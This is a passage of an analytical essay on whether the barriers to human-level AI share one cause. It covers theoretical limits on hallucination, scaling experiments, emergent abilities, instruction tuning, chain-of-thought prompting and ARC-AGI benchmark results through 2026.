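Some critics argue that certain errors would remain in a model of any size. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe five such limits, including hallucination and poor use of long inputs. One of their proofs about hallucination concerns the halting problem, which is to determine, for any computer program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues infer that a language model has to be wrong about it infinitely often:

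1. Suppose that a model answers "stops" or "runs forever" to every such question, and is wrong on only 1,000 of them.
2. Put those 1,000 questions in a table, with the right answers.
3. Build a new program that looks for each question in the table and asks the model only if the question isn't there.
4. The new program is always right, which Turing proved impossible.

The same reasoning rules out any finite number of mistakes, so the number must be infinite. The proof is sound and doesn't depend on the model's size or design.

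Giving a model tools doesn't let it solve the halting problem. Running a program shows that it stops if it stops soon, but waiting can never show that it won't stop later. The model and its tools together also form a larger program, so the proof applies to them too.

A changed objective does escape it, because the proof requires the model to answer every question. A model that can also say "I don't know" could answer "stops" only after seeing the program stop, and "runs forever" only when it has a proof. It would never be wrong, although it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues recognise this choice between refusing and guessing, and they criticise benchmarks that treat uncertainty as a wrong answer. On such a benchmark, a model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer costs c points,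 guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

The model does best to answer only when it is more than 50% sure if c = 1, or more than 90% sure if c = 9.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a more general argument. They list all models and all questions, and define the true answer to question k as something other than model k's answer. Every model is then wrong at least once, but only because they defined the truth to make it so. A second theorem claims infinitely many errors for each model, but its printed proof is faulty. It defines the true answer to question k to differ from the answer of model number k mod (k + 1). Since k mod (k + 1) always equals k, the proof again guarantees only one error per model. Choosing models by a rule that returns to each one infinitely often would repair it.

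Mohsin and colleagues also describe a limit closer to everyday hallucination. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has learned a million birthdays still can't work out the next one. Tools help because a model that can search a database doesn't need to remember birthdays, though the researchers argue that searching introduces its own errors.

Limits like the halting problem don't help decide whether barriers are separate. The proof applies to every computer program, including any hybrid that Marcus might build, and to people too if human thought is computable. No new method could remove the limit, so escaping it can't be what separates a future human-level system from present ones.

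### Barriers that show only when others have gone

Newman also argued that people can't list all the barriers in advance, because they learn little about AI's weaknesses at a kind of work until AI can attempt it. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event until somebody notices that it has never faced an opponent or played in a team, and that it can only follow plans made beforehand. Newman expected people to identify some of AI's weaknesses only when "Claude 5 or o3" did astonishing things and still couldn't write a tightly plotted novel.

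Results from Claude Fable 5 fit that prediction fairly well. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat threads and transcripts. Fable 5, the best model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, though newer models may do better. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details found only by combining several sources, a problem that appears after a model can find the files.

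Patel's own idea of AGI has changed in this way. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he will then be naming other missing pieces. An older essay on the site AI as Normal Technology describes AI's progress as a ladder with an unknown number of steps left, and notes that researchers on each step have been bad at predicting the next one.

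The continual discovery of new weaknesses is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that only two or three barriers remain, but it is weak evidence that barriers have separate causes. Under the quanta model, people would also keep finding new weaknesses, even though scale removes all of them. Someone could also have made the same argument the year before the last barrier fell. A forecaster needs to know how quickly developers deal with each new barrier, and the critics offer much less evidence on that.

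Some items on these lists aren't weaknesses of the model. Newman's list included managing a room of third-graders and reminiscing with an old friend. A reader commented on the essay that an AI lacks authority over the class and access to years of messages, and that people could give it both.

The return of an old barrier is harder to explain on the scaling view. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra is very intelligent but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a problem he thought was in the past. If scale were the common cause, a stronger model shouldn't lose an ability that weaker ones had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would make its next models nicer to work with, which suggests the problem needs separate work.

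### Marcus, LeCun and Sutskever in late 2026

The claim that language models have stopped improving is out of date, and the best-known critics now argue something narrower. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, and models have improved since.

In late 2025, Marcus wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that scaling had failed to reach AGI, as he had predicted, and called for neurosymbolic AI, world models and work on causality. In March 2026, Altman said he expected researchers to find a new network design that would be as big an improvement as the one behind today's language models. Marcus took this as a concession in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, but Altman might have meant only that a better design exists, not that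 AGI requires one. By November, Marcus was saying that companies had quietly adopted his approach. This claim lets him accept all the progress of 2026, but it makes his view hard to test. If any ordinary software around a model counts as "neurosymbolic", he can credit almost every advance to his approach, just as someone who defines "scale" broadly can credit almost every advance to scaling.

Yann LeCun, whose work helped found modern neural networks, has not changed his position. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave, at his startup AMI. In September he told a Paris audience that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His alternative, JEPA, builds an internal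 representation of its environment instead of predicting the next word.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, which Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* repeated in December. A language model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or around 100 terabytes in total. Much of what reaches the eye hardly changes from one second to the next, so the comparison probably overstates how much information the child receives. Even Mowshowitz, who is critical of Astra, says it solves extremely hard problems, so the broad claim that language models are very limited looks wrong. But solving such problems doesn't refute the narrower claim that models trained on text lack a grasp of the physical world.

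Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to establish the case for scale. He has since called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said it is now giving way to another age of research, "just with big computers". He hasn't given up on compute. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in his company, Safe Superintelligence, in July 2026 and promised it access to new hardware. In August Sutskever still hadn't said what the company was building. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* cited unconfirmed accounts of a model that updates its parameters while it reads a document, which would be a form of continual learning.

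LeCun and Sutskever doubt that scale is enough, but this doesn't imply that each barrier needs its own solution. Transformer finds that the sceptics share a belief in some basic ingredient of human intelligence that training on text can't recreate. If one missing ingredient explains both a poor grasp of physics and slow learning from experience, those barriers have a common cause, and one invention might remove both. Patel similarly argues that one better way of learning would make most practice environments unnecessary. Marcus and Newman come closer to the view that barriers are separate, since both expect AGI to take several inventions.

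## Barriers that fell as models grew

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train models of several sizes on the same text, in the same way, and give them all the same tests. Successive generations of models differ in more than size. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI also changed the mixture of text, and later generations differ in their reinforcement learning and inference compute too.

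In two published series of language models, little changes from one model to the next except the number of parameters and the compute needed to train them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the GPT-3 series, eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models from DeepMind, the largest of which, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters. Every model in both series was trained on 300 billion tokens.

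These experiments probably understate what scale can do because they keep the amount of text fixed. The refitted Chinchilla formula divides the loss above the floor into a part that depends on parameters and a part that depends on data. Going from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters shrinks the first part from 0.18 to 0.05, but with 300 billion tokens the second stays at 0.13 at any model size. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and nearly five times the text, and the formula gives it a slightly lower loss.

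### Learning a task from a few examples

Before GPT-3, developers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead used a method they called few-shot learning, in which they put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, without changing the model's parameters.

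The examples helped large models but could make small ones do worse. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the smallest model scored 43% without examples and 22% with them, while the largest rose from 76% to 86%. This is good evidence for a common cause, since the ability to use examples improved with size although nobody had worked on it separately.

Arithmetic improved more abruptly. The largest model got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and less than 10% of every harder kind of problem. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so the largest model can't have memorised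 many of the answers. It often failed to carry a one, which suggests that it had learned a procedure, though not a reliable one.

What few-shot scores measure is less clear. The blogger nost (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that a larger model might be better at the task or only better at guessing which task the user had in mind. Fine-tuning removes this ambiguity because training shows the model exactly what is wanted. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well with its few examples as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older Google model 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and BERT-Large scored 69.0. So nost thought that scale mostly made existing abilities more robust and easier to use.

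The comparison is uneven, because GPT-3 got 32 examples per task and BERT-Large trained on 125,000 in total. The explanation also fits arithmetic badly, since a request to add 48 and 76 leaves little doubt about the task. nost had expected future models not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, but published the draft with a note that some of its claims no longer seemed right. Models have since proved open conjectures, which refutes that expectation, although their ability comes from reinforcement learning as well as size.

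### Pronoun puzzles

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. People know at once that "it" means the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these puzzles in 2010 as a test of common sense, because solving them seemed to require knowledge of how objects and people behave. A test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a simple rule such as picking the nearest noun gets 50%.

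For years, Winograd schema puzzles looked like a barrier. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1%, to 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The 2019 systems were large pretrained networks that researchers had fine-tuned on similar puzzles, so these scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from the extra training.

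GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original Winograd puzzles without fine-tuning or any examples. Its training text contained a few of the puzzles, but Brown and colleagues thought this had only a small effect. They also tested eight GPT-3 models of different sizes, all trained the same way, on WinoGrande, a larger set designed to be harder. With examples in the prompt, the models scored 51%, 53%, 58%, 59%, 63%, 67%, 70% and 78%, in order of size. The smallest scored at about chance, and people score 94%. OpenAI reported 87.5% on WinoGrande for GPT-4 in 2023. This barrier seems to have fallen gradually as models grew.

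Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two of the people who built the challenge, concluded that a system can solve the puzzles without common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that researchers would find clever brute-force techniques and learn nothing about understanding. Kocijan and colleagues' main reason is that a fine-tuned model may be able to use what it knows about containers only to resolve pronouns, and not to plan how to load a van. This applies less to GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned. They also regret that the challenge didn't require systems to explain their answers. Today's chatbots can do that, though a good explanation doesn't prove that the model reasoned that way.

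If a program can pass the test without common sense, then the failures before 2018 were also poor evidence that programs lacked common sense. This is a problem for critics who list failures as barriers as well as for enthusiasts who list successes.

### Failures that critics listed

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. When the essayist Scott Alexander tried such questions on GPT-3 in 2022, it answered most of them correctly. Gwern's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* had already cited GPT-3's success on "various anti-AI challenges" as a reason to distrust researchers' forecasts.

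These reruns are weaker evidence than the size series because they compare different generations of models, and questions that critics publish can end up in the next model's training text. They do show that these particular failures were not permanent, which weakens the argument that they proved language models couldn't reason.

One failure Brown and colleagues listed was on Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is no better than guessing, and rephrasing the question several ways didn't help much. In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers, mostly at Google, reported that Chinchilla had failed in the same way, but that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times Chinchilla's training compute, did better than chance. Scale seems to have removed the barrier. But nost blamed GPT-3's failure on badly chosen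 prompts, so part of the barrier may never have existed.

Reversed words were a more persistent problem. Even the largest of the eight models restored fewer than one in 200, although it could remove stray symbols from a word two times in three. Brown and colleagues note that a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, so the model has to break up its input before it can rearrange the letters. A bigger network of the same design still receives tokens rather than letters. The barrier probably comes from how developers feed text to the model, and changing that, or having the model write out the letters one at a time, may help more than increasing its size.

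### What gained most from size, and what gained least

Rae and colleagues made the most systematic early comparison. They tested the Gopher models on 152 tasks and compared the 280-billion-parameter model with the best result from any model of up to 7.1 billion parameters. The largest model beat the best smaller one by more than 25% on 79 tasks, beat it by less than that on 57, and did no better on the other 16.

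Performance improved most with scale in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. It improved least in logical reasoning, common sense and maths, and Gopher did worse than smaller models on high-school maths and abstract algebra. Fact-checking tasks suggest why. Larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from claims that nobody had enough evidence to judge. Rae and colleagues inferred that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply.

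The percentages are relative, so a rise from 10% to 13% counts as a gain of 30%, whereas a rise from 90% to 95% counts as less than 6%, even though it halves the number of mistakes. Rae and colleagues say that common sense gained little mainly because the smaller models were already fairly good at it. That doesn't explain the small gain in maths, which the smaller models were not already good at.

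Reading comprehension shows how much the recipe matters. On RACE-h, a set of high-school reading questions with four possible answers, scores were:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher family | 417 million | 27.2% |
| Gopher family | 1.4 billion | 26.0% |
| Gopher family | 7.1 billion | 30.6% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 71.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 46.8% |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 47.9% |

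Judging by only the first three rows, reading comprehension might have seemed a barrier that scale couldn't remove. Size alone doesn't explain the last two rows, because Megatron-Turing, made by Microsoft and Nvidia, was nearly twice Gopher's size and scored 24 points lower. Rae and colleagues credit the combination of size and data. Books, for example, made up 27% of Gopher's training text and 16% of GPT-3's. Their explanation fits the broad reading of "scale", which includes data quality, much better than the narrow one.

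Rae and colleagues concluded in December 2021 that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. That year, professional forecasters had predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a test of competition problems, by June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50%. Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, and it wrote out its reasoning step by step. Rae and colleagues were right that maths needed something besides size, but that did not make progress slow, as Minerva's result came within seven months.

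### When bigger models did worse

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. An early example was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. Larger versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 and two other families gave worse answers, perhaps because they were better at imitating what people write, mistakes included. But in the Gopher family, scores improved from 1.4 billion parameters upwards, and the largest model was the first to do significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. Whether scale appears to worsen this barrier or remove it therefore depends on the model family.

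In 2022 a group led by Ian McKenzie offered prizes for tasks that show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In one winning entry, the model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question is about a bad bet that won or a good one that lost. Larger models were more likely to judge that bet by its result instead of its odds.

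Wei and colleagues then ran the eleven winning tasks on PaLM models of several sizes, up to 540 billion parameters. Scores kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose, giving a U-shaped curve, and on one they rose throughout. They suggested that such tasks contain an easy distraction as well as the real question. In the betting task, the distraction is to copy the pattern in the examples. On their explanation, the smallest models can do neither, so they guess, medium-sized models learn only the distraction, and the largest can answer the real question. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 got the betting task right after several of its smaller predecessors had done progressively worse.

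The U-shape makes forecasting difficult, because performance that falls as models grow may or may not be about to improve. On four tasks, performance was still falling at the largest model size Wei and colleagues tested, and nothing in the earlier part of a curve showed which tasks would recover.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

GPT-3's arithmetic scores and Gopher's reading scores stayed low across several model sizes and then jumped. Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in 2022 and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, forecasters can't predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. If abilities generally appear this way as models grow, forecasters can expect some barriers to fall but can't tell which will fall next.

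In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps often come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If the marker gives credit only for a completely correct answer of k digits, the score is p^k. With steady improvement in p, the scores are:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Score on 5-digit answers | Score on 50-digit answers |
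|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The 50-digit task looks impossible until the model gets nearly every digit right, and then quickly looks solved. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had called emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They then produced apparent emergence on purpose in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

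This is a strong argument against treating a jump as a sign that something new has happened inside the model. The jump still matters to users, because a bank needs every digit of a balance to be right. The argument applies best where answers have several parts. On a multiple-choice question, a model can go from wrong to right because the right option has become slightly more probable than the others, but for the score on a benchmark like RACE-h to jump, its many questions would all have to change from wrong to right at about the same model size. The quanta model, in which a network acquires each skill abruptly, also allows for real jumps.

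If the argument holds, it would help forecasters. To score 50% on answers with k parts, a model needs a per-part accuracy p of 0.5^(1/k), which is 87% for five digits and 98.6% for fifty. Someone who measured p at several model sizes could extend the curve and estimate when models would reach 50% on each task. They would get there last on the longest tasks, but rising p would explain their success on short and long tasks alike. The forecaster would have to know in advance which smaller quantity to measure, which is easy for sums and much harder for writing a good novel or planning a research project.

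Later work suggests that prediction is possible but limited. In 2024 Du and colleagues found that they could predict a model's task scores only once its loss had fallen below a certain threshold. Gadre and colleagues found that scores on individual tasks were hard to predict, but averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends. Forecasts of averages can still be wrong. The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH also expected the best score on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, to be 57% in June 2022, but it was 68%.

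### What Gwern predicted in 2022

Most evidence that scale removes barriers comes from explanations written after the fact. Gwern's essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from 2022, two years after GPT-3, instead made predictions, and Gwern later added notes on how some had turned out. The table covers the predictions about particular abilities and how companies would release them, and omits those about geopolitics and network design.

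| Prediction in 2022 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Video generation will be the next kind of media to fall | OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, and rivals followed | Hit |
| Audio will fall, and somebody will generate music | Suno and Udio did | Hit |
| Neural networks will take over prediction from tables of data | Gwern's note calls this largely true | Mostly a hit |
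| Maths might be a surprise, with automated proof near a sudden improvement | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Hit, but after more than two years |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples | Researchers abandoned the question | Open |
| Continual learning will appear naturally when a model keeps training on new data | Gwern's note says research strongly supports this, but nobody uses it in practice | Open |
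| A scaled-up successor to Gato, DeepMind's single model for many tasks, should handle robots, games, code and spreadsheets | Google moved the researchers to its chatbot | Open |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2024 | Miss |
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to let users work with models directly | ChatGPT's success made them rush to do so | Miss |

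Of these predictions, four were right, three remain open and two were wrong, which is a good record given that many researchers at the time would have rejected them. Neither wrong prediction involved scale failing to remove a barrier. One was about publicity, which Gwern calls the most important wrong prediction, and the other was too pessimistic about self-driving cars. The successes are less clearly due to scale than they look. Video and audio improved with large networks trained on large amounts of data, but Gwern's argument about maths relied on tree search and written-out reasoning as well as compute.

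The unresolved cases matter more for the dispute about separate solutions, and they remain unresolved partly because companies stopped investigating them. If scale alone produces continual learning, it is odd that no developer had used it by the time Gwern added the note. Cost and safety could explain this, since a model that keeps changing is harder to test, but the critics could also be right that something is missing.

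Adversarial robustness is a better-defined case. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered very slightly, such as a photograph with a few pixels changed, so that a network misreads it. Gwern's prediction relied on a 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. Suppose that a network with p parameters closely fits n noisy training examples, each described by d independent numbers. Let L be the most its output can change for a small change in the input. Then, roughly,

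L ≥ √(nd/p)

With a million images and d = 1,000, a network with a million parameters has an L of at least about 32, so some tiny changes to an image must have large effects on the output. With a billion parameters, the bound falls to 1. Small networks that fit their data closely therefore can't be robust in this sense, however researchers train them.

But the theorem gives only a lower limit on size, so a large network may still not turn out smooth when developers train it in the ordinary way. In a 2025 note, Gwern says the prediction is "not yet proven" and that researchers dropped the subject partly because they had shifted to small models.

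## Barriers that fell to new methods, and barriers that remain

The GPT-3 and Gopher experiments varied model size and kept the training method fixed. Researchers have also changed the method while keeping the model the same size or making it smaller.

### Following instructions

When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, probably because lists of such requests are common on the web.

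In 2022 Long Ouyang and other OpenAI researchers described how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the second network rated highly.

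Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 135 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, evaluators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time even when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

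Increasing size alone was therefore a poor way to remove this barrier. But the small model hadn't caught up with GPT-3 in knowledge. The raters were judging how well an answer served the request. OpenAI described the method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

The barrier has partly returned in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, as saying that nobody on its team who tried Astra switched back to it. But he also quotes an evaluation by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Doing what people want seems to involve several skills, and a new model can improve at one while getting worse at another.

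### Reasoning in several steps

In another study from 2022, Wei and colleagues tried a change to the prompt alone. They gave models eight solved word problems, followed by a new one. In one version the solved problems came with only their answers, and in the other they came with the working written out, which Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, three sizes of PaLM got these scores:

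| Parameters | Answer only | Working written out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Growing the model from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raises its score by 13 points when it answers without writing out its working. Writing out the working lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about a point. Both changes together raise the score by 52 points, so size and method were complements.

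Writing out the steps probably helps because a network does a fixed amount of computing for each token. A model that answers immediately has to fit all the steps into that amount, whereas a model that writes them down can spread the work over many tokens and use each result in the next step. This helps only if most of the steps are right, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote steps that were fluent but illogical.

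Developers then trained models to reason at length instead of only asking them to. OpenAI didn't publish how it made o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. It took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and rewarded it for answers that a program confirmed were correct. The model's score on AIME, a hard American maths exam for school pupils, rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek gave similar training to a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached only 47%. This supports Brockman's claim that better pretraining makes the later steps easier, though the models came from different companies and differed in more than size.

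Small models could still learn the skill from a larger one. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on solutions written by its large reasoning model, and the smaller model then scored 73%. Wei's results therefore show that small models can't produce good working unprompted, but not that they can't learn to.

A larger pretrained model improved on AIME, but scored well below a small model trained in long reasoning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, had no such training and scored 37%, against 9% for GPT-4o. The small model, o3-mini, scored 87%.

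In early 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the need for a new technique confirmed his prediction about scaling. He also argued that reasoning models improved only certain areas, such as coding and maths, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good test of the second claim because they involve neither coding nor maths.

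### ARC-AGI-1 and the limits of pretraining

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to drop shapes as if by gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

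Larger pretrained models made little progress on these puzzles. GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, and GPT-4.5 solved about 10% in early 2025. Chollet estimated that pretraining had grown about 50,000-fold in that time, so scores rose by roughly two percentage points for each tenfold increase. Scores might have jumped at some larger size, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, but nothing in the record suggested that this was near.

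Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the ARC puzzles, and 88% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained that version partly on public ARC puzzles, and the o3 it released the following April scored about 53% at best. That was still five times GPT-4.5's score, so reasoning training clearly helped outside coding and maths. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models.

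A model also turned out not to need frontier size to do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and generated altered copies of the training examples. Sutton expects this kind of built-in human knowledge to help at first and then stop helping. The same approach scored about 17% on the next version of the benchmark.

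### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched harder puzzles in March 2025. People could solve all of them without training, but o3 scored 3% that May. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.1 at 17.6% and GPT-5.2, which followed it within about a month, at 52.9%. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in 2026, and that November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents a puzzle.

Because OpenAI doesn't publish the size or training data of these models, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from size and how much from method. But some entries kept the model fixed or used little compute. The startup Poetiq took Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 31% by itself, and added software that has the model propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it. The score rose to 54% without any change to the network, but each puzzle cost far more to solve.

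Programs in ARC Prize's annual competition must run offline on limited hardware. The winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from her team. The rise isn't purely due to method, because entrants could build on better open models released in the meantime. However, none of them could run a frontier model.

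Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the examples. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds each on an ordinary processor. When they combined it with the neural system that had led the 2025 competition, the two together scored 31.5%, against the 27.6% that IntuitionLabs lists for the neural system alone. Hybrids of the kind Marcus favours can help, but this gain was small compared with the rise in neural systems' own scores over the following year.

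### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while the best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

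The scores depend on efficiency. For each level, the organisers compare the number of moves a model makes with the number made by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

score = (human moves / model's moves)², with a maximum of 1

A model that solves every level, but with 20% more moves than the human each time, scores 69%, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model fails on 30% of the games. Scores below 1% do mean failure. The organisers planned to stop each run at five times the human number of moves, so any finished level would earn at least 4%. Under that rule, a model that scores 0.37% can have finished levels carrying at most about 9% of the total weight.

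The low scores looked like failures of reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%, and traced the low scores to three recurring kinds of mistake. Three months after GPT-5.5, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto pointed out that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

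Part of the problem lay outside the network. The standard setup discards a model's reasoning after each move, though the model can carry forward notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the test with a setup that kept the reasoning between moves and summarised older material when it grew too long. Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. ARC Prize later ran newer models with a similar setup, which it calls a provider adapter. The table combines those results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Mowshowitz, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

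| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two rows allow a rough comparison. Switching to the setup with better memory added 31 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points on the standard setup and 62 on the one with better memory. The better model therefore contributed more than the better memory, but only the two together came close to 100%, while Sol on the standard setup scored under 8%.

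In the standard setup, extra thinking also made up for some of the lost reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at its highest setting. The cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model makes fewer moves when it thinks harder. When the setup kept the reasoning, Astra scored at least 98% at every effort level from medium up.

Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, so the adapted setup should help in many other long tasks as well. This weakens the objection that the setup is an unfair aid. Chollet rules out software written to solve the benchmark, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had hand-written software for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which suggests why the distinction matters. The standard setup is also becoming less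 of a handicap. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on it.

### Why outsiders can't explain the jump

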